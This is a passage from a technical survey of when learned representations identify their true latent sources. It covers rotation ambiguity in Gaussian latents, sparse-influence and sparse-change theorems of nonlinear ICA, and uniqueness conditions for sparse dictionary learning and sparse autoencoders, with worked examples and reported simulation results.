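The proof measures how much correlation each kind of nonlinearity costs. Any coordinate of r with mean zero and variance one splits into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, using the Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another under a Gaussian distribution. The part of degree k has a correlation of ρᵏ between the two inputs. With ρ = 0.9, that is 0.9 for the linear part, 0.81 for the quadratic part and 0.729 for the cubic part. If the parts make up fractions w₁, w₂, … of the variance, the total correlation is

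w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + … ≤ ρ,

and it reaches ρ only if the coordinate is entirely linear. This is also why the spiral no longer works as a counterexample. It preserves the Gaussian distribution at each moment, but it bends the latent space and so makes neighbouring inputs less alike.

If training stops short of the optimum, the recovery is approximate. Suppose the matching loss exceeds its minimum by δ and the covariance matrix of the representation differs from the identity by ε. Then the squared distance between the representation and the nearest rotation of z, summed over all N coordinates, is at most D + (ε + D)², where D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)). For ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.018 and ε = 0, the bound is 0.11.

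Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse for independent latent variables whose distribution stays constant over time and whose changes consist of a predictable part plus independent noise. If every optimal representation with uncorrelated, unit-variance coordinates is linear in the latents, the latents are Gaussian. For other distributions, the most predictable function of a latent variable is monotonic but nonlinear.

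This result is compatible with Comon's theorem because the two concern different ambiguities. In linear ICA, the mixing is assumed to be linear, and the question is whether the rotation can be recovered from the data. In LeJEPA, the Gaussian assumption helps remove the nonlinear distortion but leaves the rotation unknown.

The theory held up well in simulations. With 2,048 latent variables and a nonlinear mixing function, a linear regression from the representation to the true latents reached an R² above 0.999, compared with 0.77 from the raw observations. With 4,096 latents, the representation's R² dropped to 0.66, but raising the batch size from 256 to 1,024 brought it back to 0.999. The network's architecture matched the mixing function in these simulations, so they tested the theorem more than realistic training.

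A simulated robot arm with two joints was a harder test, because the network received only rendered images. When the researchers drew the joint angles from the assumed Gaussian process, R² reached 0.95. When the angles came from an arm carrying out a learned task, R² never exceeded 0.5. The same renderer produced both sets of images, so the difference came from how the arm moved. The task movements broke several assumptions at once, including the Gaussian distribution and the equal correlation of all latents, so the experiment does not show which one mattered most.

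The researchers also tried representations with fewer dimensions than latent variables. With eight latents and M < 8 dimensions, the network recovered about M of the latents well and the rest poorly, instead of storing all eight in superposition. The researchers leave open when a network would use superposition.

The remaining rotation does not change the plan found by a planner that relies only on distances in the latent space, as Klindt and colleagues prove. But it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to interpret single coordinates, and an SAE cannot solve it. If the representation is exactly standard Gaussian, rotating the SAE's encoder and decoder together gives a different dictionary with the same reconstruction error and sparsity, so the data provide no basis for choosing one set of atoms over another.

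Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) point out in *DSReg* that no criterion based only on the distribution of such a representation can find the rotation. They describe a household robot with a coordinate that blends the positions of a cup and a knife, so changing it to move the cup also moves the knife. Their solution uses information about which observations each latent variable affects, because a rotation that blends two variables also blends their effects.

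## What is identified when each source affects few observations, or few sources change at once?

The term "sparsity" refers to three different assumptions. Sparse activity, which SAEs rely on, means that most sources are zero at any moment. Sparse influence means that each source affects only some of the observed variables. Sparse change means that only a few sources differ between two related samples, such as consecutive frames of a video.

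Sparse activity, sparse influence and sparse change do not imply one another. The brightness of a film scene is never zero and affects every pixel, but it rarely changes from one frame to the next. A stopwatch running in the corner of the picture changes in every frame but affects only a few pixels. Sparse influence and sparse change can therefore help identify sources that are always active, and both can work under nonlinear mixing, where independence alone fails.

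### Isolating a source by its influence

The support of the mixing function's Jacobian is the set of entries ∂xᵢ/∂zⱼ that are nonzero for at least some values of the sources. We can write it as a table with a 1 wherever a source affects an observation:

| | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₃ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In their 2022 paper on nonlinear ICA, Zheng and colleagues call a mixture structurally sparse if, for every source, some set of observations has only that source in common. If Fᵢ is the set of sources that affect xᵢ, every source k needs a set of observations Cₖ with

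⋂ Fᵢ = {k}, taken over all i in Cₖ.

In the table, x₁ and x₃ share only z₁, x₁ and x₂ share only z₂, and x₂ and x₃ share only z₃. The condition holds even though every observation mixes two sources.

The condition holds exactly when, for every pair of sources, each affects at least one observation that the other does not. It would fail if z₁ affected only x₁, because z₂ also affects x₁.

The theorem applies to any fitted model that matches the data and whose Jacobian has no more nonzero entries than the true one. Under some further conditions, each recovered variable is then

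ẑᵢ = hᵢ(z_π(i)),

where π is a permutation and each hᵢ is an unknown invertible function. If the mixing also preserves volume and the sources are independent Gaussians, hᵢ can only rescale and shift.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that z₁ depended on ẑ₃ as well as ẑ₁. Then ẑ₃ would affect every observation that z₁ affects, including x₁. But the limit on nonzero entries forces ẑ₃ to affect exactly the observations that z₃ affects, and x₁ is not one of them.

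### When influences cancel

This argument assumes that influences do not cancel. A change in ẑ₃ could reach x₁ through both z₁ and z₂, and the two effects could offset each other exactly. The theorem therefore requires the Jacobian to vary enough between data points, and it excludes fitted models in which a dependency cancels everywhere. Zheng and colleagues expect this assumption to hold almost always when there is enough data.

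That seems too optimistic, because the table above allows an exception. Suppose the mixing is linear, with the table's ones and zeros as coefficients, and the sources are independent standard Gaussians. Every observation then has variance 2, and every pair has covariance 1. The matrix with rows (1.41, 0, 0), (0.71, 1.22, 0) and (0.71, 0.41, 1.15) gives the same distribution. Both matrices have six nonzero entries, so counting them doesn't favor the true one.

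Nonlinear mixtures have the same problem. Hyvärinen and Pajunen's method of building independent components from ranks produces this triangular pattern for any smooth data, with x₁ depending on one component, x₂ on two and x₃ on three. Only the assumption about cancellation rules out this construction, and the data cannot confirm that assumption because it concerns the fitted model.

For linear mixtures of Gaussian sources, Zheng and colleagues prove a separate theorem with a stricter condition. For every group of two or more sources, the number of observations the group affects, minus the rank of the part of the mixing matrix where their influences overlap, must be larger than the number of observations any single member affects. In the table, z₁ and z₂ together affect three observations and overlap in one, which gives 3 − 1 = 2. The condition fails because each of them also affects two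 observations. It would hold if every source affected two additional observations that no other source affects. The sparsest mixing matrix would then be the true one, for almost all values of its nonzero coefficients. Sparse influence can therefore rule out rotations of the sources that independence alone cannot.

### More observations, and sources that affect everything

The 2022 theorem for nonlinear mixtures requires equal numbers of observations and sources. Zheng and Zhang (2023), in *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity*, extend it to mixtures with more observations than sources, where the condition is much easier to meet. They generated random tables in which each entry was 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the share that met the condition approached 100% as they added observations.

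With m observations, the chance that one given source's reach lies inside another's is (3/4)ᵐ. For ten sources, the expected number of such ordered pairs is about 5 with ten observations, 0.3 with twenty and 0.001 with forty. Half of the entries in these tables are ones, so the condition depends more on whether the sources' reaches differ than on whether they are small.

But a single source that affects every observation, such as a very loud speaker in a room full of microphones, breaks the condition for all the others, because it also affects every observation they affect. Zheng and Zhang handle such cases by dividing the sources into two groups. Sources in the first group are independent and meet the structural condition among themselves. Sources in the second group can depend on one another and affect every observation, but their distribution must change with an observed auxiliary variable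 u.

If the second group has n_D sources, n_D + 1 sufficiently different values of u are enough to recover it as a block. Each source in the first group is then recoverable up to its own invertible function. With ten sources, two of them in the second group, this requires three values of u, whereas earlier theorems that require all sources to vary with u need 21. Separating the two sources within the block requires five values, and the two sources must be independent for each value of u. The extension therefore allows some sources to have widespread influence, but it is no longer fully unsupervised because it relies on u.

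### Recovering regions of a Venn diagram

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, ask what we can still recover when the structural condition fails and no auxiliary variable is available. For any two groups of observations, K and V, I_K and I_V are the sets of sources that affect them. The main theorem states that a model with a sufficiently sparse Jacobian separates three sets of sources from one another: those that affect both groups (I_K ∩ I_V), those that affect K but not V (I_K \ I_V), and those that affect V but not K (I_V \ I_K). The theorem again assumes that the Jacobian varies and influences do not cancel.

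Comparing several groups divides the sources more finely. With three observed variables, the sets I₁, I₂ and I₃ form a Venn diagram with seven regions. One region contains the sources that affect x₁ and x₂ but not x₃. Comparing x₁ with x₂ separates these sources from those that affect only one of the two, and comparing the pair (x₁, x₂) with x₃ separates them from those that affect x₃. Similar comparisons isolate each of the other six regions as a block. If a region contains only one source, that source is recovered up to an invertible function.

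Zheng and colleagues state that this does not require independent sources, but one direction of the separation does require independence. Suppose z₁ affects only x₁, while z₂ affects x₁, x₂ and x₃. A rival model could replace z₁ with z₁ + z₂ and leave z₂ unchanged. Since x₁ already depended on both sources, the Jacobian gains no nonzero entries, and the rival fits equally well. It recovers the shared source, z₂, but its estimate of the exclusive source, z₁, also contains z₂. The proof relies on independence between the two sources to rule this out.

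If both the true and the fitted sources are independent, the rival solution is ruled out, because z₁ + z₂ is not independent of z₂. Leaving cancellation aside, it is then enough that no two sources affect exactly the same set of observations. This is a much weaker requirement than structural sparsity, and even an almost full table can meet it.

In simulations with three to five latent variables, Zheng and colleagues trained VAEs with a penalty on the Jacobian. The MCC was between 0.80 and 0.84 when the influences were diverse enough, compared with 0.38 to 0.55 for a baseline with dense influences. The penalty seems to explain only part of this gap, because training without it still gave scores of 0.68 to 0.73. Using the Hessian penalty instead, which has no identifiability guarantee, gave scores of 0.78 to 0.84.

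They also added the Jacobian penalty to three generative models and tested them on three image data sets with known factors. Adding the penalty gave the best average in 16 of 18 comparisons with the original models and with versions that penalized the latent variables directly. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between the three training runs.

### Changing a few sources at a time

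Sparse changes can identify the sources even when every source affects every observation. *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations* (Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio, 2022) gives the example of scrolling through a document, which changes only one hidden variable, the position on the page, but changes most of the pixels.

In their model, a fixed set of unknown shifts δ₁, …, δₘ of the sources produces altered observations x̃ₖ = g(z + δₖ). The sources can have any continuous distribution that covers the whole space, so they need not be independent. The learner trains an encoder f and guesses a shift δ′ₖ for each alteration, such that

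f(x̃ₖ) = f(x) + δ′ₖ.

The proof has two steps:

1. The same shift of the sources must always produce the same shift of the recovered variables. If the shifts span all d dimensions, this forces ẑ = Az + c for some invertible matrix A.
2. If every true shift changes one source and every guessed shift changes one recovered variable, then A turns each axis into another axis. It can therefore only permute and rescale.

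The first step needs a regularity condition. If a source always moves by exactly 1, the distorted variable z + 0.1 sin(2πz) also moves by exactly 1, so the equation alone does not rule it out.

The learner need not know which source moved or by how much. But if several sources move together, the learner has to know which shifts affect the same block, and can then recover only the blocks. Overlapping blocks can make it possible to separate the sources within them. Suppose an agent first moves each of two balls both horizontally and vertically. The recovered horizontal position of ball 1 could then be a blend of its true horizontal and vertical positions. Next, the agent moves both balls horizontally, and then both vertically. By the same theorem, the recovered variable could now blend only the horizontal positions of the two balls. Since both constraints apply, the recovered variable depends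 only on the horizontal position of ball 1.

Ahuja and colleagues ran simulations with up to 20 latent variables, in which each shift changed a single variable. The MCC was 0.99 when they applied every shift to every sample. When they applied one random shift per sample, which is more realistic, the MCC fell to 0.88 for 20 Gaussian variables and 0.82 for 20 uniform ones. For rendered images of two to four balls, also with one shift per image, it was at least 0.97.

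### Natural video and sparse mechanisms

Nobody has to perturb the sources deliberately if they already change sparsely over time. Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, assume independent standard Gaussian sources whose next values follow

p(z′ | z) ∝ exp(−λ Σᵢ |z′ᵢ − zᵢ|^α), with α < 2.

Small values of α mean many tiny changes and a few large jumps. If the fitted model has the same α and λ and reproduces the distribution of pairs of consecutive images, it recovers the sources up to order and sign.

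This is because any rival must preserve the probability of every transition. Suppose one source changes by 1 and the other stays fixed. After a rotation by 45°, both coordinates change by about 0.71. With α = 1, the sum in the formula rises from 1 to 1.41, so the rotated transition is less likely. With α = 2, the Gaussian case, the sum stays at 1, which is why LeJEPA leaves a rotation undetermined.

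Klindt and colleagues measured more than 300,000 transitions of objects in natural videos and found that α ≈ 0.5 fitted the changes in position and size best. This is good evidence for sparse change in video. But they also found that position and apparent size often change together, which violates an assumption of their theorem.

Sparsity can also mean that each variable has few causes of change. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2021) describes a scene with a tree, a robot and a ball, in which a remote control steers the robot. The tree's position depends only on its own past, while the robot also responds to the remote control and to collisions with the tree. If a recovered variable mixed the tree with the robot, it would seem to respond to the remote control too, which would add a connection to the causal graph.

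Lachapelle and colleagues first use variation in the past states and actions to identify the sources up to a linear transformation, as in nonlinear ICA with an auxiliary variable. Choosing the sparsest graph then removes the remaining linear mixing, if the true graph meets a condition on its connections. Unlike Ahuja and colleagues, they require the sources to be independent given the past and to follow an exponential family distribution.

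### Dense activations

The assumption of sparse influence fits a language model's activations poorly. Under the linear representation hypothesis, the Jacobian is the matrix of feature directions. A typical direction in a 768-dimensional space has no coordinates that are exactly zero, so every feature affects every coordinate. All the features then fall into a single region of the Venn diagram, and the theorems cannot separate any of them. Two further assumptions are also violated, because the Jacobian is constant and the mixing is not invertible under superposition.

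The pattern of zeros is also not necessarily meaningful, because rotating the whole activation space can make a feature that affected one coordinate affect all of them without changing the information in the activations. Sparse influence makes more sense between learned features. Zheng and colleagues cite the Jacobian SAEs of Farnik and colleagues (2025) as support for penalizing influence in language models. Those SAEs penalize the Jacobian between the features before and after a network component, so they are not evidence that features affect few coordinates of h.

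Changes remain sparse after such a rotation, because the set of features that changed does not depend on the coordinates of h. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) trains an autoencoder to reconstruct the difference between the activation vectors of two texts from as few concept changes as possible. Concepts that never differ within a pair cancel out, so the language model may represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions. The directions of the concepts that do vary must still be linearly independent, so there can be no more of them than activation dimensions.

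Joshi and colleagues' condition on the changes has the same form as structural sparsity, but it applies to pairs of texts instead of observations. For any two varying concepts, some pairs must change the first but not the second. The table above would meet this condition if its rows were three equally common kinds of pair, each changing two of three concepts. Replacing the first concept with the sum of the first two would raise the average number of changes per pair from 2 to 2.33, so a sparsity constraint would exclude the blend. When both concepts in the sum change, their changes cancel exactly with probability zero, because Joshi and colleagues assume that the sizes of the changes vary continuously. Under these assumptions, the recovered changes match the true ones up to permutation and scaling. The continuity assumption is doubtful for concepts such as grammatical gender or the language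 of a word, which are close to discrete.

They tested the method on the final layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, and measured MCC against labelled concepts:

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Best ordinary SAE | Supervised linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, one varying concept (language) | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Words, two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
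| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The theory predicts the large gain for correlated concepts, since sparse change does not require the concepts to be independent. On the real data sets, the advantage over ordinary SAEs was much smaller. On sycophancy and refusal, the linear probe scored far higher than either kind of autoencoder, which shows that the activations contained information that neither isolated. The theorem assumes that the number of varying concepts is known, while the experiments used as many latent variables as activation dimensions. In a separate test, increasing the number of latent variables beyond the number of varying concepts lowered the MCC substantially, although steering became more accurate.

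Joshi and colleagues built the word pairs to differ in chosen concepts and took contrasting pairs from existing benchmarks for the other tests. They suggest that randomly paired texts would also work, but two random texts can differ in almost any concept. If the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, too many concepts would vary across these pairs for the theorem to apply.

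## When is a sparse linear code unique?

Sparse activity is the assumption behind SAEs. In its simplest version, the mixing is linear and there is no noise, so every observation is x = Dz, where the dictionary D has n rows and m columns (the atoms), and the code z has at most k nonzero entries. The features need not be independent, and there can be more atoms than dimensions. We can ask whether x determines z when D is known, and whether many values of x determine both D and the codes when only x is observed.

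### When the dictionary is known

Whether a sparse code is unique depends on the spark of D, the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. If spark(D) > 2k, every k-sparse code is unique. Suppose z and z′ are both k-sparse and Dz = Dz′. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. If z − z′ were nonzero, 2k or fewer columns of D would be linearly dependent, which contradicts spark(D) > 2k. So z = z′.

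The condition is also necessary. If 2k or fewer columns are dependent, some weighted sum of them is zero. Moving half the terms to the other side of the equation gives two different k-sparse codes for the same vector.

Any n + 1 vectors in n dimensions are dependent, so the spark is at most n + 1 and k is at most n/2. Almost every matrix has this maximum spark. A random dictionary in 768 dimensions has a spark of 769, far more than the 81 needed for k = 40. Two parallel atoms reduce the spark to 2, but nearly parallel atoms do not affect it, even though a little noise would hide which of them was active.

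The restricted isometry property (RIP) takes near ties into account. A matrix has this property for s-sparse vectors, with constant δ, if

(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Dv‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖²

for every v with at most s nonzero entries. If it holds for s = 2k with δ < 1, two k-sparse codes that differ by v produce observations at least √(1 − δ)‖v‖ apart. This implies spark(D) > 2k, and it also limits how much noise can change the code.

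The coherence μ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different atoms. For atoms of length one, the RIP constant δ for s-sparse vectors is at most (s − 1)μ. If μ is below 1/(2k − 1), then RIP holds for 2k-sparse vectors with δ < 1, so the spark is above 2k.

Of the three, only coherence is easy to compute, because it just requires comparing pairs of atoms. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) point out in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that even deciding whether a matrix meets the spark condition is NP-hard. For 4,096 atoms and k = 40, a brute-force check would cover about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 columns.

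Coherence gives only weak guarantees for dictionaries of this size. Among 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, some pair must have an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.033, so coherence can never guarantee uniqueness beyond k = 15. For a random dictionary, the largest similarity is about 0.19, and the guarantee holds only up to k = 3. A single pair of atoms with a similarity of 0.5 reduces this limit to k = 1.

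Random matrices do much better than their coherence alone would guarantee. With high probability, they satisfy RIP once n ≥ Ck log(m/k) for some constant C. For k = 40 and m = 4,096, k log(m/k) is about 185, so 768 dimensions are enough if C is no larger than about 4. An SAE's trained dictionary is not random, however, so this result does not show that it satisfies RIP, even approximately.

A unique code can still be hard to compute. According to Shi and colleagues, if a single linear map is to recover every combination of k active features, the number of dimensions it needs grows nearly quadratically with k. Sparse optimization, which searches for a sparse code separately for each observation, needs a number that grows linearly with k, up to a logarithmic factor. For k = 40, ignoring constants, the linear map needs 1,600 dimensions and sparse optimization needs 185.

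### Three directions in a plane

Take three atoms of length one at 120° to each other:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

Any two are independent, but d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 0, so the spark is 3. Codes with one active atom are therefore unique, and codes with two need not be. The observation x = 2d₁ + d₂ has three codes with two active atoms:

(2, 1, 0), (1, 0, −1) and (0, −1, −2).

They differ by multiples of (1, 1, 1), because adding the same number to all three coefficients leaves x unchanged.

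Only the first of these codes has no negative coefficients. Every point in this plane has exactly one non-negative code with at most two active atoms. We can find it from any other code for that point by subtracting the smallest coefficient from all three. The atoms divide the plane into three sectors, and each point's code uses the two atoms that border its sector.

Many SAEs allow only non-negative coefficients, which can make a sparse code unique but doesn't always. Two different non-negative k-sparse codes for the same x differ by a nonzero vector v with Dv = 0 that has at most k positive and at most k negative entries. Here every nonzero v with Dv = 0 has three entries of the same sign, so non-negative 2-sparse codes are unique. They are not unique with the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) from the earlier example of overcomplete ICA, where v = (1, 1, −1) has two positive entries and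 one negative. The observation (1, 1) then has two non-negative codes, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

### Finding the atoms where subspaces cross

Now suppose D is unknown. If k = 1, every observation is a multiple of one atom, so the data lie on m lines through the origin. Any other dictionary with m atoms needs one atom for each line, so it has the same atoms up to order and scale.

If k = 2, each observation lies in a plane spanned by two atoms. If the spark is above 4, the plane of atoms 1 and 2 and the plane of atoms 1 and 3 meet only in the line through atom 1. Once we know the planes, we can therefore find the atoms from where the planes cross. Without the spark condition, planes can also cross in a line that contains no atom. For example, with four atoms in three dimensions, the plane of atoms 1 and 2 crosses the plane of atoms 3 and 4 in such a line.

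The data must contain different supports. If atoms 1 and 2 were only ever active together, we could find their plane, but any two directions in it would fit equally well. We also need several samples on each support, because any two observations lie in a plane through the origin. A plane stands out only when it contains at least three observations.

In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) prove that one set of k·C(m, k)² codes, each k-sparse, is enough to identify every dictionary of m atoms with spark above 2k. Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k atoms out of m. If another dictionary with m atoms also reproduces all the resulting observations with k-sparse codes, its atoms and codes equal the true ones up to permutation and scaling.

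The proof has four steps:

1. Put k·C(m, k) samples on each of the C(m, k) supports, and choose the coefficients so that any k samples on the same support are linearly independent.
2. The rival's codes also have only C(m, k) possible supports. So among the samples on a true support S, at least k share the same rival support S′.
3. These k samples span the whole k-dimensional subspace of the atoms in S. They also lie in the subspace of the rival atoms in S′, which has at most k dimensions, so the two subspaces are equal.
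4. Intersecting the matched subspaces gives matching subspaces for sets of k − 1 atoms, then k − 2, and so on down to single atoms.

The theorem's only assumptions about the rival dictionary are its number of atoms and the sparsity of its codes. An earlier theorem by Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) needs only (k + 1)·C(m, k) samples, but it also requires the rival to meet the spark condition and excludes certain coincidences in the data. Cohen and Gillis (2018) object in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* that excluding these coincidences essentially assumes uniqueness.

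Hillar and Sommer show that random coefficients reduce the number of samples needed. For any given dictionary that meets the spark condition, k + 1 random codes on each support are enough with probability one. If the supports are also random, they give ((k + 1)/β)·C(m, k) as the number of samples for a failure probability of at most β. In the table, C(m, k) is 45 for the example with ten atoms and about 3 × 10⁹⁶ for an SAE with 4,096 atoms and 40 active features.

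| Samples | Sufficient number | m = 10, k = 2 | m = 4,096, k = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed codes that work for every dictionary | k·C(m, k)² | 4,050 | 4 × 10¹⁹⁴ |
| k + 1 random codes on every support | (k + 1)·C(m, k) | 135 | 1 × 10⁹⁸ |
| Random codes on random supports, β = 5% | ((k + 1)/β)·C(m, k) | 2,700 | 3 × 10⁹⁹ |

The formula in the last row relies on a rough approximation. The relevant quantity is the number of random samples needed to see every support at least k + 1 times. For ten atoms, about 500 samples are enough with 95% probability.

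No such correction helps with the SAE, because even a trillion activation vectors could contain at most 10¹² of the 3 × 10⁹⁶ supports. The theorem therefore can't establish that SAE features are unique at this size. They may still be unique, because the amount of data the theorem specifies is sufficient but nobody has shown that it is necessary. Hillar and Sommer note that dictionary learning succeeds with less data in computer experiments.

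They also describe an experiment in which researchers compressed image patches of 16 × 16 pixels to half their size with a random matrix and learned a sparse dictionary for the result. The atoms looked like noise, and nobody could have interpreted them by inspection. But the codes were right. When the researchers correlated them with the original patches, they recovered the edge-like patterns that sparse coding usually finds in images.

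### Fewer supports, extra atoms and noise

Many features never occur together, so we can't realistically expect the data to contain every possible support. Garfinkle and Hillar prove uniqueness with far fewer. Their main condition is that, for every atom, the supports containing it have no other atom in common. This is the structural sparsity condition from the previous section, with samples in place of observed variables. They also require each atom to belong to the same number of supports, r.

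For example, we can arrange the atoms in a circle and use every run of k neighbours, which gives m supports with r = k. If m = k², we can arrange them in a square grid and use its rows and columns. Each atom is then the only one shared by its row and its column, so r = 2. With k = 64, 128 supports are enough for 4,096 atoms.

But the proof still requires an enormous number of samples on each support. The rival's codes can use any of the C(m, k) supports, so the second step needs more than (k − 1)·C(m, k) samples on each true support. With the circular arrangement, the total is m(k − 1)·C(m, k) + m, which is 460 samples for m = 10 and k = 2, and about 5 × 10¹⁰¹ for the SAE. If k stays fixed, or if the rival uses only a polynomial number of supports, the requirement grows polynomially with m. In Garfinkle and Hillar's simulations with few supports, a small fraction of the theoretical number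 was usually enough.

Their theorem also covers dictionaries with too many atoms. A dictionary with fewer than m atoms cannot fit the data. If the fitted dictionary has m̄ atoms, with m̄ ≥ m and m̄(r − 1) < mr, it contains at least

m − (r − 1)(m̄ − m)

of the true atoms. Suppose that we fit 100 atoms too many to data from 4,096. With the grid, at least 3,996 true atoms survive. With the circle and k = 40, the guarantee covers only 196, and with 105 extra atoms it covers just one. These are worst cases, and they do not tell us what an SAE of the wrong size actually learns.

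With noise, recovery is approximate. If the fitted dictionary reproduces every noiseless observation Dz to within ε, and ε is small enough, each true atom lies within C₁ε of a rescaled fitted atom. The constant C₁ depends on the angles between the subspaces and on how well the samples fill them, and there is no known efficient way to compute it in general.

The limit on ε matters because tolerating too large an error can merge two features into one. Suppose the atoms are perpendicular and of length one, and each sample equals one atom. If we tolerate an error of 0.71, a single atom halfway between the first two, (0.5, 0.5, 0, …), is close enough to both to replace them.

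Garfinkle and Hillar also show that the atoms can be identifiable when the codes are not. Their example has six atoms in five dimensions: the coordinate directions e₁ to e₅ and v = e₁ + e₃ + e₅. Each sample uses two neighbouring atoms on the circle e₁, e₂, e₃, e₄, e₅, v. The spark condition fails for k = 2, because e₁, e₃, e₅ and v are dependent. The data still determine all six atoms, because no two of the observed supports together contain those four. But the observation v − e₅ also equals e₁ + e₃, so it has two codes, each with two active atoms.

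### Dictionaries without excess atoms

The required numbers can be much smaller if the atoms are linearly independent, so that m is at most n. D then determines the code of every observation, so only D remains to be found. Cohen and Gillis work with m hyperplanes, each spanned by all the atoms except one. An observation lies on one hyperplane for every atom it does not use, so a k-sparse observation lies on at least m − k of them. Finding the atoms is equivalent to finding these hyperplanes.

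Consider q observations on one true hyperplane, spread out so that any m − 1 of them are linearly independent. Suppose that a rival dictionary does not have this hyperplane. Each of its m hyperplanes can then contain at most m − 2 of the observations, because m − 1 of them would determine the true one. But every observation has to lie on at least m − k of the rival's hyperplanes, so

q(m − k) ≤ m(m − 2).

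If every true hyperplane contains more well-spread observations than this allows, the dictionary is unique. The total number of samples is of order m³/(m − k)², which is about 76,000 for 768 atoms when about a tenth of them are inactive in each sample.

Uniqueness depends on where the observations lie as well as how many there are. With three atoms and k = 2, nine observations can be enough for a unique decomposition if the three planes contain four, three and two of them. But nine observations with three on each plane can have two decompositions, which disproves a 2005 theorem by Georgiev and colleagues. Cohen and Gillis build such cases by drawing two random dictionaries and placing observations only where a hyperplane of one meets a hyperplane of the other, so that every observation is sparse in both dictionaries. With four atoms and k = 3, this gives 32 observations with two decompositions.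 Such coincidences have probability zero in randomly generated data.

The theorem is less useful for very sparse codes, because its condition on the spread becomes impossible to meet. For m = 10 and k = 2, it requires 11 observations on each hyperplane, any nine of them linearly independent. These observations have at most 22 active coefficients across the hyperplane's nine atoms, so some atom is active in at most two observations. The remaining observations, at least nine of them, lie in the span of the other eight atoms, so they cannot be independent. The condition is also impossible to meet with 768 atoms and k = 40. A probabilistic model handles very sparse codes more easily. Cohen and Gillis cite results showing that roughly m log m random samples suffice when k is at most of order √m.

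### Minimizing an L1 loss

In all of these theorems, sparsity is measured by the number of nonzero coefficients. In practice, researchers often minimize the L1 norm (the sum of the coefficients' absolute values) instead, because it is easier to optimize. The two criteria can have different solutions, even when each has a unique solution.

If three atoms in the plane satisfy d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 0, then x = 2d₁ + d₂ has three codes with two active atoms: (2, 1, 0), (1, 0, −1) and (0, −1, −2). Minimizing the L1 norm gives a unique answer, (1, 0, −1), which is wrong if the true code was (2, 1, 0). Also requiring non-negative coefficients recovers (2, 1, 0).

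The L1 norm can also favour a denser code when the sparse one is unique. Consider five atoms of length one in four dimensions:

(−1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1) and (0.7, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1).

The atoms have spark 5, so codes with two active atoms are unique. The true code for the observation (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1) is 0.7 times the first atom plus the last atom, which has an L1 norm of 1.7. Another code uses three atoms, the second, third and fourth, with coefficients 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, and its L1 norm is only 1.1. Requiring non-negative coefficients would not help, because both codes already satisfy that constraint. The true code has the larger L1 norm because its two atoms partly cancel.

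For a known dictionary D, minimizing the L1 norm recovers every k-sparse code if and only if, in every nonzero v with Dv = 0, the k largest absolute values add up to less than the sum of the rest. RIP with a sufficiently small δ guarantees this, but a spark above 2k does not.

When the dictionary is unknown, L1 minimization can also choose the wrong atoms. Suppose that two atoms of length one are 10° apart, and that each is active half of the time, independently, with a standard normal coefficient. Samples with one active atom lie on two lines, so minimizing the number of nonzero coefficients finds the true atoms. With these atoms, the L1 norm of the coefficients averages 0.80 per sample. The average falls to 0.74 if we replace them with two perpendicular blends of length one, one along their sum and one along their difference, so minimizing the L1 norm does not recover the true atoms.

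Most guarantees for this loss are local. *Local Identifiability of ℓ1-minimization Dictionary Learning* (Wu and Yu, 2015) gives a sufficient and almost necessary condition for the true dictionary to be a local minimum, assuming random sparse coefficients and a square, invertible dictionary. *Unique Sharp Local Minimum in ℓ1-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning* (2019) gives an example in which the true dictionary is a local minimum but not the global one, so training that reached the lowest possible loss would not recover it.

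### Adding the volume of the dictionary

In *Global Identifiability of ℓ1-based Dictionary Learning via Matrix Volume Optimization*, Hu and Huang (2023) change the objective so that the true dictionary is the global minimum. For a square dictionary, they minimize the volume |det D| while keeping the L1 norm of each atom's coefficients across all samples at or below one.

Let Z be the matrix of true coefficients, with one row per atom, each scaled to L1 norm one. The main condition, which they call sufficient scattering, is equivalent to

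‖wᵀZ‖₁ ≥ ‖w‖₂ for every w,

with equality only when w has at most one nonzero entry. This means that every blend of sources with weights of length one has a larger L1 norm than a single source. If the coefficients are independent, normal and never zero, the two norms are the same on average, and the rotation stays unknown as usual. If each coefficient is nonzero only 10% of the time, an equal blend of two sources has an L1 norm about 37% larger.

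We can prove this by writing the coefficients of any rival solution as WZ for some invertible matrix W. The constraint limits the L1 norm of each row of WZ to one, so by the condition every row of W has length at most one. The determinant of a matrix is at most the product of the lengths of its rows, so |det W| ≤ 1. The rival solution's dictionary is DW⁻¹, so its volume is at least that of D. The volumes are equal only if W just reorders the sources and changes their signs.

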